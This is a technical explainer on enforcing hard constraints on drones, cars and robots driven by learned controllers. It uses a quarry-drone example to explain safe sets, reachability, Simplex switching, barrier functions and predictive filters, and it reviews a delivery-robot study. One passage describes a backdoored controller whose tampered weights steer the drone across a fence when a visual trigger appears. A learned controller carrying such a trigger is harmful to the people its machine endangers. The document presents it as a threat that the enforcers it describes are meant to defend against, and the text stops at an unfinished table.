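# Hard behavioural constraints on cyber-physical systems with learned controllers

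## What can go wrong with a learned controller, and what a hard constraint is

A hard behavioural constraint is a condition on what a machine does that must hold however much it reduces performance. "Never leave the survey area" could be one for a drone, and "never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft" could be one for an aircraft in formation. Drones, aircraft, cars and robots are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and moves things in the physical world. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *cyber-physical systems CPS*, defines the term broadly enough to include energy supply and manufacturing.

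Hard constraints matter more as machine learning supplies more of the software in cyber-physical systems. A learned controller is a component trained on data, such as a neural network, that chooses actions or plans. An engineer writes down a conventional controller's law and can analyse it on paper, whereas a network's behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights that nobody chose individually. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe drones and road vehicles that increasingly use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, for perception, reasoning and planning. They point out that a strong benchmark score for such a model does not establish that the whole vehicle stays within its operational limits.

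### Errant and corrupted controllers

For example, a drone might photograph a quarry by flying in parallel strips and turning at the end of each one. A public road runs along the quarry's eastern side, and the drone must never cross the fence line between the quarry and the road. A neural network receives the camera image and the survey plan and outputs acceleration commands.

Suppose every training flight was in dry weather, and the drone now flies after a night of rain. Standing water reflects the sky, the network misreads the scene, and at the end of a strip it keeps commanding full speed towards the fence. The controller is errant, meaning that it acts wrongly through error, with no attacker involved.

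Now suppose somebody altered the file of weights before installation. The drone surveys faultlessly for weeks, until its camera picks up a particular arrangement of coloured tarpaulins on the ground and the network commands full speed towards the fence. This controller is corrupted, and an attacker can get the same result by tampering with the training data, feeding the network false inputs, or taking over the computer it runs on.

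An observer on the road could not tell the two cases apart, but ruling them out takes different evidence. An error occurs with some frequency under given conditions, even if that frequency is hard to estimate. The tarpaulin attack has no natural frequency, because the attacker decides when it happens and has a strong incentive to pick a situation that the tests left out.

### Why testing and penalties leave the worst case open

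Testing is the first safeguard, but it gives evidence about only a finite number of runs. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) describes roads and quarries as open environments, where nobody can list all the situations in advance. The dangerous situations are in the long tail of rare ones. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that showing an acceptable failure rate for automated driving by brute-force testing would take hundreds of millions of miles. They add that conditions drift away from the training data after deployment, so a controller that passed its tests last year may meet situations this year that no one tested.

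The numbers are worse in aviation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the commercial threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. If failures arrive independently and at a constant rate, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the system meets that threshold. A thousand drones flying day and night would take over 340 years. If the network were retrained partway through, it would be unclear how many of the earlier hours still counted. No amount of testing without the tarpaulins would expose the altered weights.

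The second common safeguard works during training. In reinforcement learning a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, and the designer can subtract a penalty whenever it breaks a rule. If $r$ is the reward for the task and $h$ measures how far the machine has gone past a limit, the program maximises

$$r - \beta\,\max(h, 0),$$

where the weight $\beta$ sets the price of a violation. A price is something an optimiser will pay when the bargain is good enough. Say that cutting a corner near the fence saves time worth 1 unit of reward on each flight, that a crossing costs 1,000 units, and that gusts push the drone across once in 2,000 such flights. The expected penalty is half a unit, so a perfectly trained controller cuts the corner. With a price of 10,000 it leaves that corner alone, and still cuts another where the drone crosses once in 20,000 flights.

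Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAITH* that a small penalty weight can permit violations, while a large one can make the controller over-cautious. They trained a network to correct another network's unsafe commands, with a penalty in the correcting network's training objective, and tested it on a simulated mass with a position, a speed and limited acceleration. The results depended sharply on the penalty weight. At the maximum weight they chose, every run that started from a recoverable state stayed within the limits. At half that weight 99.99 per cent of such runs did, and at a quarter 0.01 per cent did. They state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee even at the maximum weight.

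A more careful variant replaces the penalty with a cap on the expected total cost of violations, and the training algorithm looks for the best behaviour under that cap. Because the cap applies to an average, a drone allowed one crossing per thousand flights can still cross the fence on every thousandth flight. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to these caps because they can permit rare catastrophes on single runs. Their own formulation requires the machine to avoid every failure state at all times with probability exactly one. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), such soft-constraint methods typically provide assurance only after training has converged, and then only on average or in the limit.

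Oh and colleagues also ran the comparison, using a simulated car on two tasks with five random seeds each. A budget method and a plain learner whose episodes ended at the first violation both accumulated violations during training. A filter that checked before each action whether the car could still stop safely had none. But a penalty or budget has not yet had its full effect during training, and the plain learner's count did level off. The experiment is therefore good evidence about protection during training but weaker evidence about finished controllers, to which the objection from averages still applies.

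Any caution that a controller learns from a penalty is stored in its weights, so an attacker who rewrites the weights can remove it.

### A small trusted component in the command path

The alternative is to stop relying on the learned controller for safety. An enforcer is a trusted component that sits between the learned controller and the actuators (the motors, brakes or control surfaces), checks each command, and replaces those that would break a constraint. Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the enforcer receives the current state $x$ and the desired command $u_{des}$ and outputs the actual command $u_{act}$. It must keep $u_{act}$ as close to $u_{des}$ as the constraints allow. In many designs, the replacement command comes from a simple, verified backup controller that makes the vehicle brake, climb or circle. An enforcer can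 also adjust a command without taking over completely.

The arrangement is attractive because the enforcer needs little information and no model of quarries, photographs or survey plans. The proof of its correctness covers every possible $u_{des}$, so the proof gets no harder when the network grows and still holds after the operator retrains it. The command can even come from a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016, and whose aircraft automatically recovered from the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

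The same feature means that the proof holds whether the learned controller is errant or corrupted. The enforcer checks a command to move at full speed towards the fence in the same way, whatever produced it. This holds only if the attacker has compromised nothing beyond the learned controller. If the enforcer runs on the compromised computer, or relies on a position signal that the attacker can falsify, it no longer has the independence that the proof requires.

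An enforcer doesn't justify using a bad controller either. Hobbs and colleagues intend it to raise confidence in a system whose main controller is already trusted to some degree. If a drone's network heads for the fence on every strip, the enforcer will keep the drone inside the quarry, but the drone will take very few photographs.

### States, actions and the safe set

Proofs about an enforcer require exact definitions. The definitions below follow *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that put several rival methods into a common language, and Hobbs and colleagues, whose terms differ slightly.

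The *state* $x$ is a set of variables sufficient to describe the system and predict how it will behave. For the drone and the fence, two numbers will do: the distance $s$ that remains and the speed $v$ towards the fence. An *action* $u$ is whatever the machine can set afresh at each control cycle, here its acceleration, and it must come from a set $U$ that reflects what the motors can deliver. A *disturbance* $d$ stands for everything the model does not predict, such as wind, a worn motor or plain modelling error. The *dynamics* give the next state:

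$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).$$

The *failure set* $F$ contains the states that must never occur. Everything outside it is the *constraint set*, the states that violate no constraint at this moment. Designers often write the constraint set as a list of inequalities, $\varphi_i(x) \ge 0$. For two aircraft in formation, Hobbs and colleagues use the distance between the aircraft minus 30 metres as $\varphi_i$, so the aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart. For the drone, the single inequality $s \ge 0$ is enough.

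Safety for all time means that $x_k$ stays out of $F$ at every step $k$, without end. No computer can check an endless sequence of steps, and the way round this is the idea the rest of the field is built on. A set of states $\Omega$ is *controlled-invariant* if there is a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an available action to each state, such that

$$f(x, \pi(x), 0) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega.$$

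The zero stands for no disturbance; in a robust version, the same condition must hold for every disturbance in a stated range. If $\Omega$ also contains no failure state, it is a *safe set*. We then need to check only one step instead of every future step, because a machine in $\Omega$ always has an action that keeps it in $\Omega$ at the next step, and so it can stay there forever.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish controlled invariance from *forward invariance*, which depends on the particular controller used. A set is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once inside the set, never leaves while that controller is running. If the drone's backup controller brakes at only half of what the motors can do, perhaps to protect the camera mount, then the set of states from which it can keep the drone safe is smaller than the set from which some controller could.

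Safe sets are easy to find. For example, all the positions in which a drone sits on the ground with its motors off form one. But such a set may be too restrictive to be useful. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return a household robot that never moves. Designers want a large safe set, and the largest is the *maximal safe set* $\Omega^*$, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel. It contains every state from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system inside the constraint set forever. People who speak of "the" safe set usually mean this one. An enforcer that uses a smaller set is still sound, but it is less permissive, meaning that it allows less of the truly safe behaviour.

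### Forty metres

The drone flies straight at the fence at 20 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.

At 30 metres from the fence, the drone is still in the constraint set and would pass a test of its position against the map, but it is certain to cross. Even under full braking, it reaches the fence two seconds later at 10 m/s, half its initial speed, and stops 10 metres beyond it. Turning does not help, because with a long straight fence only acceleration directly away from it reduces the closing speed, and the drone is already accelerating in that direction as hard as it can.

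The maximal safe set for this example contains the states with $s \ge v^2/10$ when the drone is approaching and $s \ge 0$ when it is stationary or moving away. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve for a spacecraft nearing an obstacle, with an acceleration limit of one unit.

| Distance to fence | Speed towards it | In the constraint set? | In the safe set? | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
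| 60 m | 20 m/s | yes | yes | stops 20 m short |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | yes | yes, on its edge | stops at the fence |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | yes | no | stops 10 m beyond |
| 30 m | 15 m/s | yes | yes | stops 7.5 m short |
| 5 m | 10 m/s | yes | no | stops 5 m beyond |

No rule based on position alone can reproduce the fourth column. A fixed margin of 30 metres is too small at 20 m/s, and while 40 metres is enough at that speed, it keeps the drone needlessly far away at 2 m/s, when it could stop within 40 centimetres and take its photographs right up to the fence. The enforcer therefore has to represent the constraint together with the drone's dynamics.

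Zhang and colleagues show that a filter can fail when it leaves out the system's dynamics. They trained controllers on their simulated mass behind different filters. With a filter that used the true dynamics, every run stayed within the limits. Another filter used a simplified model in which speed can change instantly, as if braking took no distance. At a cautious setting, it kept 99.95 per cent of runs within the limits, with a lower reward, but at a bolder setting it kept none within them.

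The safe set also determines which commands an enforcer has to block. Suppose the enforcer checks ten times a second and the drone is 43 metres from the boundary, flying towards it at 20 m/s. If the drone is commanded to hold its speed, a tenth of a second later it will be 41 metres away and need 40 to stop, so the enforcer can allow the command. If it is commanded to accelerate at 5 m/s², it will be just under 41 metres away at 20.5 m/s and need 42 to stop, so the enforcer must block the command. Once the drone is outside the safe set, no enforcer can prevent it from crossing the boundary, and hard braking can only make the crossing slower and shorter, so every guarantee of this kind assumes that the machine starts inside the safe set.

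### Worst case, probability and operating conditions

So far we have assumed still air. If a tailwind can cancel up to 1 m/s² of the drone's braking, we can restate the guarantee in two ways.

A worst-case guarantee, which Hsu and colleagues call robust, requires the system to stay out of $F$ at every step for every sequence of disturbances within a stated bound. For the drone, this means a margin of 50 metres, based on a deceleration of 4 m/s². A probabilistic guarantee requires the system to stay out of $F$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, given a distribution of disturbances. Suppose wind records show that the loss exceeds 0.5 m/s² on one approach in a thousand. A margin of about 44.4 metres then keeps the drone out of $F$ with 99.9 per cent probability on each approach, and lets it survey more than five metres of additional ground.

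In a thousand approaches flown right up to that margin, with independent winds, the chance of at least one crossing is about 63 per cent. Hsu and colleagues note that some methods bound the risk only at each time step or over a limited horizon, rather than for all time. A small $\delta$ of either kind can add up to a large risk over a season.

They consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable where uncertainty is high and little is at stake, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are warier about automated driving, because extreme events are improbable by nature and a statistical assessment can omit them. A corrupted controller adds a further difficulty. The figure of one in a thousand applies when the drone's behaviour is unrelated to the wind, but an attacker can make the network rush the fence only on gusty days. The worst-case margin covers this attack too, as long as the wind stays within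 the bound.

But the designer needs some basis for choosing the bound, and a larger bound restricts the drone more. If the designer allows for a loss of 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 200 metres, which may be more than the length of the quarry. If the designer allows for 5 m/s², the drone cannot be guaranteed to stop from any speed towards the fence.

Both kinds of guarantee are conditional. Hsu and colleagues say that a guarantee sets out the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failure, in reply to the complaint that rigorous methods promise "absolute safety". The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. For the drone, they would include a maximum wind speed, a maximum payload, a minimum battery charge, a minimum accuracy for the position signal, and a correct map of the fence. According to Hess and colleagues, the applicable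 safety standards require an automated system to detect when it is nearing or leaving this domain and to start a controlled fallback.

The 5 m/s² braking deceleration in the calculation is one of these conditions. If a heavier camera reduces it to 4 m/s² and the enforcer's model isn't updated, the model will still show that intervening 41 metres from the road is early enough. In still air, the drone would stop 9 metres past the road's near edge.

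A safety proof also depends on the map, which can go out of date within hours. On 1 October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) put the time at about ten in the morning, with no injuries reported. The crane had arrived at 5:30 that morning and its crew erected it between 7:30 and 8:00, according to US accident investigators' preliminary findings, as given in Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Whatever caused the collisions, an enforcer working from the previous day's map would not have had the crane in its failure set, so its proof would have remained sound even if the drone flew into the crane.

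## Keeping a vehicle inside a safe set: switching, filtering and prediction

The quarry drone's enforcer needs only one inequality, $s \ge v^2/10$, because two variables describe the drone's approach and full braking is always the best response. Most machines need more variables, and many have more than one way to avoid a violation. Engineers have developed several kinds of *safety filter* for them. A safety filter is an enforcer for state constraints that passes safe commands unchanged and alters or replaces the rest. These filters differ mainly in how the designer finds a safe set and in what happens to a command that would take the machine out of it.

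### The perfect filter

The best conceivable filter would override a command only when that command could take the machine out of the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$. Hsu and colleagues state that such a filter always exists. For each state $x$, let $U_s(x)$ be the set of available actions that keep the next state inside $\Omega^*$ under every disturbance within the stated bounds. Then there is a filter $\kappa(x, u)$ such that:

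- $\kappa(x, u)$ belongs to $U_s(x)$ whenever $U_s(x)$ is not empty;
- $\kappa(x, u) = u$ whenever $u$ already belongs to $U_s(x)$;
- the filtered system, started inside $\Omega^*$, never enters the failure set.

For the drone at 43 metres and 20 m/s, checked every tenth of a second as before, $U_s$ contains every acceleration from −5 m/s² to about 2.45 m/s².

The second half of the result is that the best score any safe controller can achieve on a task equals the best score a controller with no safety rules can achieve when its commands go through $\kappa$. A controller that is safe against every disturbance must choose from $U_s(x)$ at every step, because any other action could take the machine to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. The filter therefore never changes such a controller's commands, so the best safe controller keeps its score when filtered. Conversely, every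 controller becomes safe when filtered, so no filtered controller can beat the best safe score.

One team can therefore train the network without considering fences and leave safety to the filter. However, the equality applies to the best achievable controller, and a network trained without the filter may fly poorly once the filter starts overriding it. The larger difficulty, as Hsu and colleagues say, is that nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest.

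### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the method that aims at $\Omega^*$ itself. It treats the problem as a game between the controller, which steers away from failure, and the disturbance, which pushes towards it. The designer first chooses a function $g(x)$ that is negative exactly in the failure set. For the drone, the distance $s$ will do. The computation then runs backwards from a horizon of $H$ steps, starting with $V_H(x) = g(x)$:

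$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u \in U}\ \min_{d \in D}\ V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the controller always picks the best action and the disturbance is always the worst one in its permitted range $D$.

The calculation has to look far enough ahead, or an unsafe state can appear safe. In still air, the drone at 30 metres and 20 m/s is 12.5 metres from the fence after one second of full braking, so a one-second horizon gives a value of 12.5. A two-second horizon gives 0 and a four-second horizon gives −10. Longer horizons do not change the value because the drone has stopped by then. In most problems the value also stops changing after finitely many steps. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ then make up $\Omega^*$, and the maximising action in each state is the best available escape. A filter built on $V$ lets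 a command through if the value after the next step would be at least zero, and otherwise applies the escape action.

For an approaching drone, $V = s - v^2/10$, which is the distance left over after full braking. Other machines rarely have such a formula, so a computer stores $V$ at the points of a grid over all the states. With a hundred values per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. Each additional variable requires a computer with a hundred times the speed and memory. A fuller model of a drone has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation), which makes $10^{24}$ points, more than any computer can store. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables.

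Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, computed the value function of a two-variable pendulum on a grid of 101 by 201 points in roughly a minute on an ordinary laptop. At the same time per point, a six-variable grid with a trillion points would take that laptop over ninety years. To handle larger systems, researchers have tried splitting a machine into smaller subsystems, building special hardware, and approximating $V$ with a neural network. A network can handle many more variables, but Hsu and colleagues caution that a filter relying on a learned value function alone has no guarantee.

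Most working designs therefore accept a smaller safe set that somebody can find and check.

### Simplex: a monitor, a switch and a backup controller

The *Simplex architecture* limits the safe set to the region where a trusted backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state, and a decision module connects either the learned controller or the backup controller to the actuators. The module never blends their commands, so one controller always has full control.

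Give the drone a backup controller that brakes at 5 m/s² and then hovers. The monitor reads distance and speed every 0.1 seconds, and between readings the network's commands go to the motors unchecked. If the monitor considers only the state, the designer must assume the worst possible command during that tenth of a second, which is acceleration towards the fence at 5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the drone travels

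20 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 2.025 m

and reaches 20.5 m/s. It then needs 20.5² / (2 × 5) = 42.025 metres to stop, so the switch must act at 44.05 metres.

Part of that margin causes false interventions. If the network's command is only to hold 20 m/s, the drone can safely continue to 42 metres before the switch has to act. A monitor that checks the proposed command as well as the state can allow this. In the algorithm Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts the state one step ahead under the proposed command, and accepts the command only if the backup controller could safely take over from that state.

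The monitor can answer that last question by checking whether the predicted state lies in a region that engineers worked out beforehand. Or it can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as hovering at rest. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so its safe set might consist of circles that it can fly indefinitely. With simulation, engineers don't have to work out a large region in advance, and the method handles a changed map or payload better, but small errors in the model grow as the simulated path gets longer.

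A switch also needs a rule for giving control back. Suppose the drone reaches 44.00 metres at 20 m/s, and the state-only switch applies full braking. A tenth of a second later, the drone is at 42.025 metres and 19.5 m/s. The switching distance at that speed is 41.975 metres, so an *unlatched* switch returns control to the network, which accelerates at full power. At the next reading the switch has to brake again, this time all the way to a standstill. The motors have gone from full braking to full acceleration and back within two tenths of a second. This rapid switching, called *chattering*, wears out actuators and makes a car ride unpleasant.

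A *latched* switch keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the drone having stopped or an operator having approved the release. This removes the chattering but makes interruptions longer. Wabersich and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a fixed holding time, where a short hold leaves the chattering in place, while a long one may mean that the learned controller is rarely in control.

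### Barrier functions: limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A Simplex switch leaves the network alone until late in the approach and then brakes at full force. A *control barrier function* spreads the intervention out. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge (and has nothing to do with the overshoot $h$ in the earlier penalty formula). The filter limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

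$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

Far inside the set, $h$ is large and is allowed to fall quickly, but on the edge it is not allowed to fall at all. The constant $\gamma$, in units of one per second, limits the fraction of the remaining margin that the machine can use up per second.

The obvious candidate for the drone, $h = s$, doesn't work. Its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition puts no limit on the command. Hobbs and colleagues give the same example as a warning. A function that does work is the spare stopping distance,

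$$h = s - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $a$ is the available braking of 5 m/s². Let $u$ be the acceleration towards the fence. Then $s$ changes at the rate $-v$ and $v$ at the rate $u$, which gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{a}\,u = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right).$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for $u$ while the drone is approaching gives the most acceleration towards the fence that the filter may allow:

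$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the spare distance at 60 metres is 20 metres and the acceleration limit is 0, so the drone may hold its speed but not increase it. The limit is −2.5 m/s² (half braking) at 50 metres and −5 m/s² (full braking) at 40 metres.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle, choosing the available action closest to the network's command $u_{des}$ that satisfies the limit:

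$$\min_{u \in U}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - u_{des}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

With one direction of motion, this means taking the smaller of the command and the limit. A machine with several motors needs a solver. If the actions enter the equations of motion linearly, the problem is a convex quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

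Choosing $\gamma$ means choosing between early, gentle braking and late, hard braking. The table shows a drone that arrives at 20 m/s while the network commands constant speed throughout.

| $\gamma$ (per second) | Braking begins at | Hardest braking on the way in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 120 m | about 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | about 4.7 m/s² |
| 4 | 45 m | practically 5 m/s² |

At the lowest $\gamma$, the drone never uses more than about half its maximum braking, but it starts to slow down 80 metres earlier than it has to. As $\gamma$ grows, the filter behaves more like a switch that triggers at 40 metres.

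The derivation assumes that the filter recomputes the limit continuously, but a real filter holds each command for a whole control cycle. Suppose $\gamma$ is 10 per second and the drone is 44 metres from the fence, moving at 20 m/s. The formula allows +5 m/s², which is full acceleration. After a tenth of a second the drone is 41.975 metres from the fence and needs 42.025 metres to stop, so it will cross the fence line by 5 centimetres. For a control cycle of length $\Delta t$, Hsu and colleagues require $\gamma$ to be below $1/\Delta t$, which is 10 per second here. This rule still neglects the change in the dynamics within a cycle, and they note that practical filters usually enforce a slightly stricter condition.

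Before relying on a barrier function, the designer has to prove that in every state in the set, some available action satisfies the condition. The drone meets this requirement because the limit never drops below −5 m/s² while $h$ is positive or zero. If the camera mount allowed only 2.5 m/s² of braking and the formula still used 5, the optimisation would have no solution closer than 50 metres at 20 m/s with $\gamma = 1$. For complicated machines with limited actuators, finding a valid $h$ is an open research problem. Where the reachability value function $V$ is smooth, it qualifies as a barrier function, but the designer then has to compute $V$. This is why $h$ and $V$ have the same formula for the approaching drone.

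Barrier functions have nevertheless worked on fast machines. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone that flew at 100 km/h while such a filter kept its human pilot from flying it out of a permitted area. The filter needed little enough computation to run on board, and it used a simulated backup manoeuvre instead of an explicit formula for the safe set.

### Predictive filters: keeping an escape plan

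A *predictive filter* extends the idea of a simulated backup. In every control cycle, a solver searches for a complete plan of $N$ steps that begins as close as possible to the network's command and ends somewhere known to be safe:

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{des} - u_0 \rVert$$

subject to the machine's dynamics, with every planned state in the constraint set, every action in $U$, and the final state in a small *terminal set* where the machine can remain safely. For the drone, the terminal set might be hovering inside the fence.

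At 43 metres and 20 m/s, with a command of 5 m/s², the solver finds no plan that starts with that command and stops in time. The closest first action that still lets the drone stop in time is about 2.45 m/s², so the filter sends that to the motors. At the same speed, the filter lets the drone hold its speed but not accelerate at 42 metres, imposes braking of about 2.5 m/s² at 41 metres, and imposes full braking at 40 metres. In this simple case the predictive filter behaves like the perfect filter, passing every safe command, and the transition from full acceleration to full braking takes about four metres.

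Only the first action of each plan reaches the motors. The filter discards or revises the rest in the next cycle, so the drone may fly strips all day without ever carrying out an escape. The guarantee is proved by induction. If there was a valid plan in the last cycle and the drone flew its first step, the remaining steps are still valid, and adding one more step inside the terminal set makes a full plan again. If the solver fails in some cycle, the drone can follow the plan it already has.

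The horizon has to be long enough for the drone to reach the terminal set. In twenty steps of 0.1 seconds, the drone can slow by only 10 m/s. If the terminal set is hovering, a twenty-step filter would have no valid plan for a drone flying at 20 m/s, even a kilometre from the fence. The filter would need at least forty steps, and a longer plan takes longer to compute.

In return, the filter can use escape manoeuvres that no one specified in advance. If the drone is flying at 20 m/s and a two-metre-wide mast is 30 metres ahead, it is too late to brake, but a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves the drone 5.6 metres in the 1.5 seconds before it reaches the mast. A Simplex design whose only backup is braking would have taken over about 44 metres from the mast. A predictive filter can leave the network in control for longer if there is room to go round.

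A variant that needs less computation simulates only one fixed backup manoeuvre. Hsu and colleagues use it to prove a result relevant to the crane that was missing from the previous day's map. They consider a robot that explores static, unmapped surroundings while its sensors gradually mark space as free. The robot never collides if the filter rejects every action after which the robot could not brake to a stop within the space already marked free. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position perfectly and that its sensors never mark occupied space as free, though cameras in particular may violate the second assumption.

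Wind can push a vehicle off any of these plans. Designers commonly surround each plan with a *tube* containing every path that disturbances up to an assumed bound could produce, and require the whole tube to clear the obstacles. If a gust exceeds that bound, there may be no valid plan. Designers then often let the solver violate the constraints by as little as possible, but Wabersich and colleagues note that the vehicle might not return to the safe set afterwards.

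### The methods compared on a pendulum

Wabersich and colleagues tested a filter of each type on the same simulated pendulum, a 2 kg weight on a one-metre rod, balanced upright by a motor that can exert at most 3 newton-metres. The rod must stay within 0.3 radians of vertical and move at less than 0.6 radians per second. This is difficult because the motor can hold the rod still only up to about 0.15 radians from vertical. For six seconds, a deliberately adversarial input signal commanded full torque in one direction, then the other, then the first again. An ordinary stabilising controller then took over.

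All the filters kept the rod within its limits. The simple switch had a small safe set and chattered. Reachability gave a much larger set, with fewer interventions and less chattering. The barrier function removed the chattering but allowed a smaller set than reachability. A predictive filter with a twenty-step horizon had a large safe set, acted smoothly and changed the input least overall, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. With a two-step horizon, the predictive filter was among the most intrusive.

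The comparison also included an ideal filter that knew the entire input signal in advance. It overrode the input only during roughly the first two seconds and interfered far less in total than any practical filter. The practical filters differed little from each other by comparison. Much of their interference therefore came from not knowing the upcoming commands, and a better safe set can't remove that part.

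| Method | Permissiveness | Computation | Style of override | What the designer must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | the region the backup can handle, often small | a lookup or a short simulation in each cycle | abrupt, can chatter | backup controller, its region, monitor and switch |
| Barrier function | the set where $h \ge 0$, often below the maximum | a small optimisation in each cycle | gradual | that an available action always satisfies the condition |
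| Predictive filter | close to the maximum with a long horizon | a large optimisation in each cycle | usually smooth | terminal set, model, and a solver that finishes in time |
| Reachability | the maximum, up to grid error | very heavy beforehand, light in flight | abrupt at the edge | model and numerical error |

The pendulum is a favourable case for reachability because it has only two variables. The simulation also used exact dynamics and exact measurements, so it gives little evidence of how well each method tolerates a wrong model.

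These methods are often combined. A slow predictive filter can plan while a fast barrier filter corrects the motor commands between plans. Reachability analysis can also supply the safe set, with a barrier condition limiting how quickly the vehicle approaches its edge.

### A switch with two backup controllers on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to make Simplex less restrictive without adding much computation, and tested the result on hardware. They chose switching over a barrier filter partly because small fluctuations near the edge of a safe set can turn the barrier constraint on and off rapidly. The smooth pendulum result is consistent with this, since the pendulum had no sensor noise.

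Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot, designed for pavement deliveries, must stay within one metre of the path it follows. Whether a backup controller can recover from a given error depends on how sharply the path bends, and a single recovery region that works for every bend is small. They divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and computed a recovery region for each range before the robot drove. During driving, the monitor checks the upcoming bends and accepts only states that belong to all the relevant regions. Checking one candidate backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and they checked 24.

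One backup controller drives at 1.0 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The learned controller's command passes if either backup could recover from the state it leads to. During a recovery, control can move from the slow backup to the fast one.

The first tests used the same equations as the proofs. In each of four set-ups the robot drove 1,000 random paths, and on every run a fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path, even though the monitor looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. With both backups available, the switch acted at an average error of 0.439 metres, compared with 0.406 metres for the slow backup alone and 0.392 for the fast one. Having both therefore gave the main controller a modest three centimetres or so more room than the slow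 backup alone.

The one-step version failed in Gazebo, a more realistic simulator that added wheel slip and sensor noise. The table gives the largest deviation in the fault-injection tests on circular paths. The simulator runs used one backup at a time, and the robot runs also used the two together.

| How far ahead the monitor looks | Gazebo simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
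| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

On the physical robot, only the 15-step version stayed within one metre in every configuration. The abstract's claim that the architecture maintains safety under fault injection omits this qualification. At 10 steps, each backup controller was safe on its own, but the pair exceeded the limit three times in 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to cases where the fast backup took over directly. The feature that gave the main controller more room also reduced the margin that the real robot needed.

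The proofs covered a robot whose wheels never slip and whose motors respond at once. Looking 15 steps ahead, a number chosen by trial and error, compensates for slip and motor delay. The evidence that this works is therefore statistical. There were no violations in 70 interventions, which at 95 per cent confidence is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 24. Jäger and colleagues propose including slip, motor delay and acceleration limits in the offline analysis, so that a proof could replace the tuning.

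The robot also drove on an urban track, controlled by a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. The monitor used a 12-step lookahead. The three runs averaged one short intervention each, excluding those at the start and finish, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. These runs had no injected faults, so they mainly show that the switch interferes little with a competent network.

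The decision module used little of the robot's 50-millisecond control period. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained why the worst case was nearly 150 times the average, or established an upper limit by formal timing analysis.

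## Rules about order and time, and which of them can be enforced

A safe set specifies which states are acceptable, but some rules depend on how the machine reached its state. Suppose the quarry has a blasting area, zone B, and the drone must stay out of it until the site controller radios a clearance. A drone in zone B can have the same position and speed whether or not the clearance came first, so no inequality in those variables can express the rule. The enforcer must therefore store a record of relevant past events, and its designer needs a language for rules about order and time.

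### Two languages for rules about time

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) treats a flight as a sequence of time steps. At each step, a basic statement such as "the drone is in zone B" is either true or false. LTL combines these statements using the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), along with operators about time. X means "at the next step", G means "now and at every later step", F means "now or at some later step", and $p\,U\,q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ does.

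| Rule in words | Formula |
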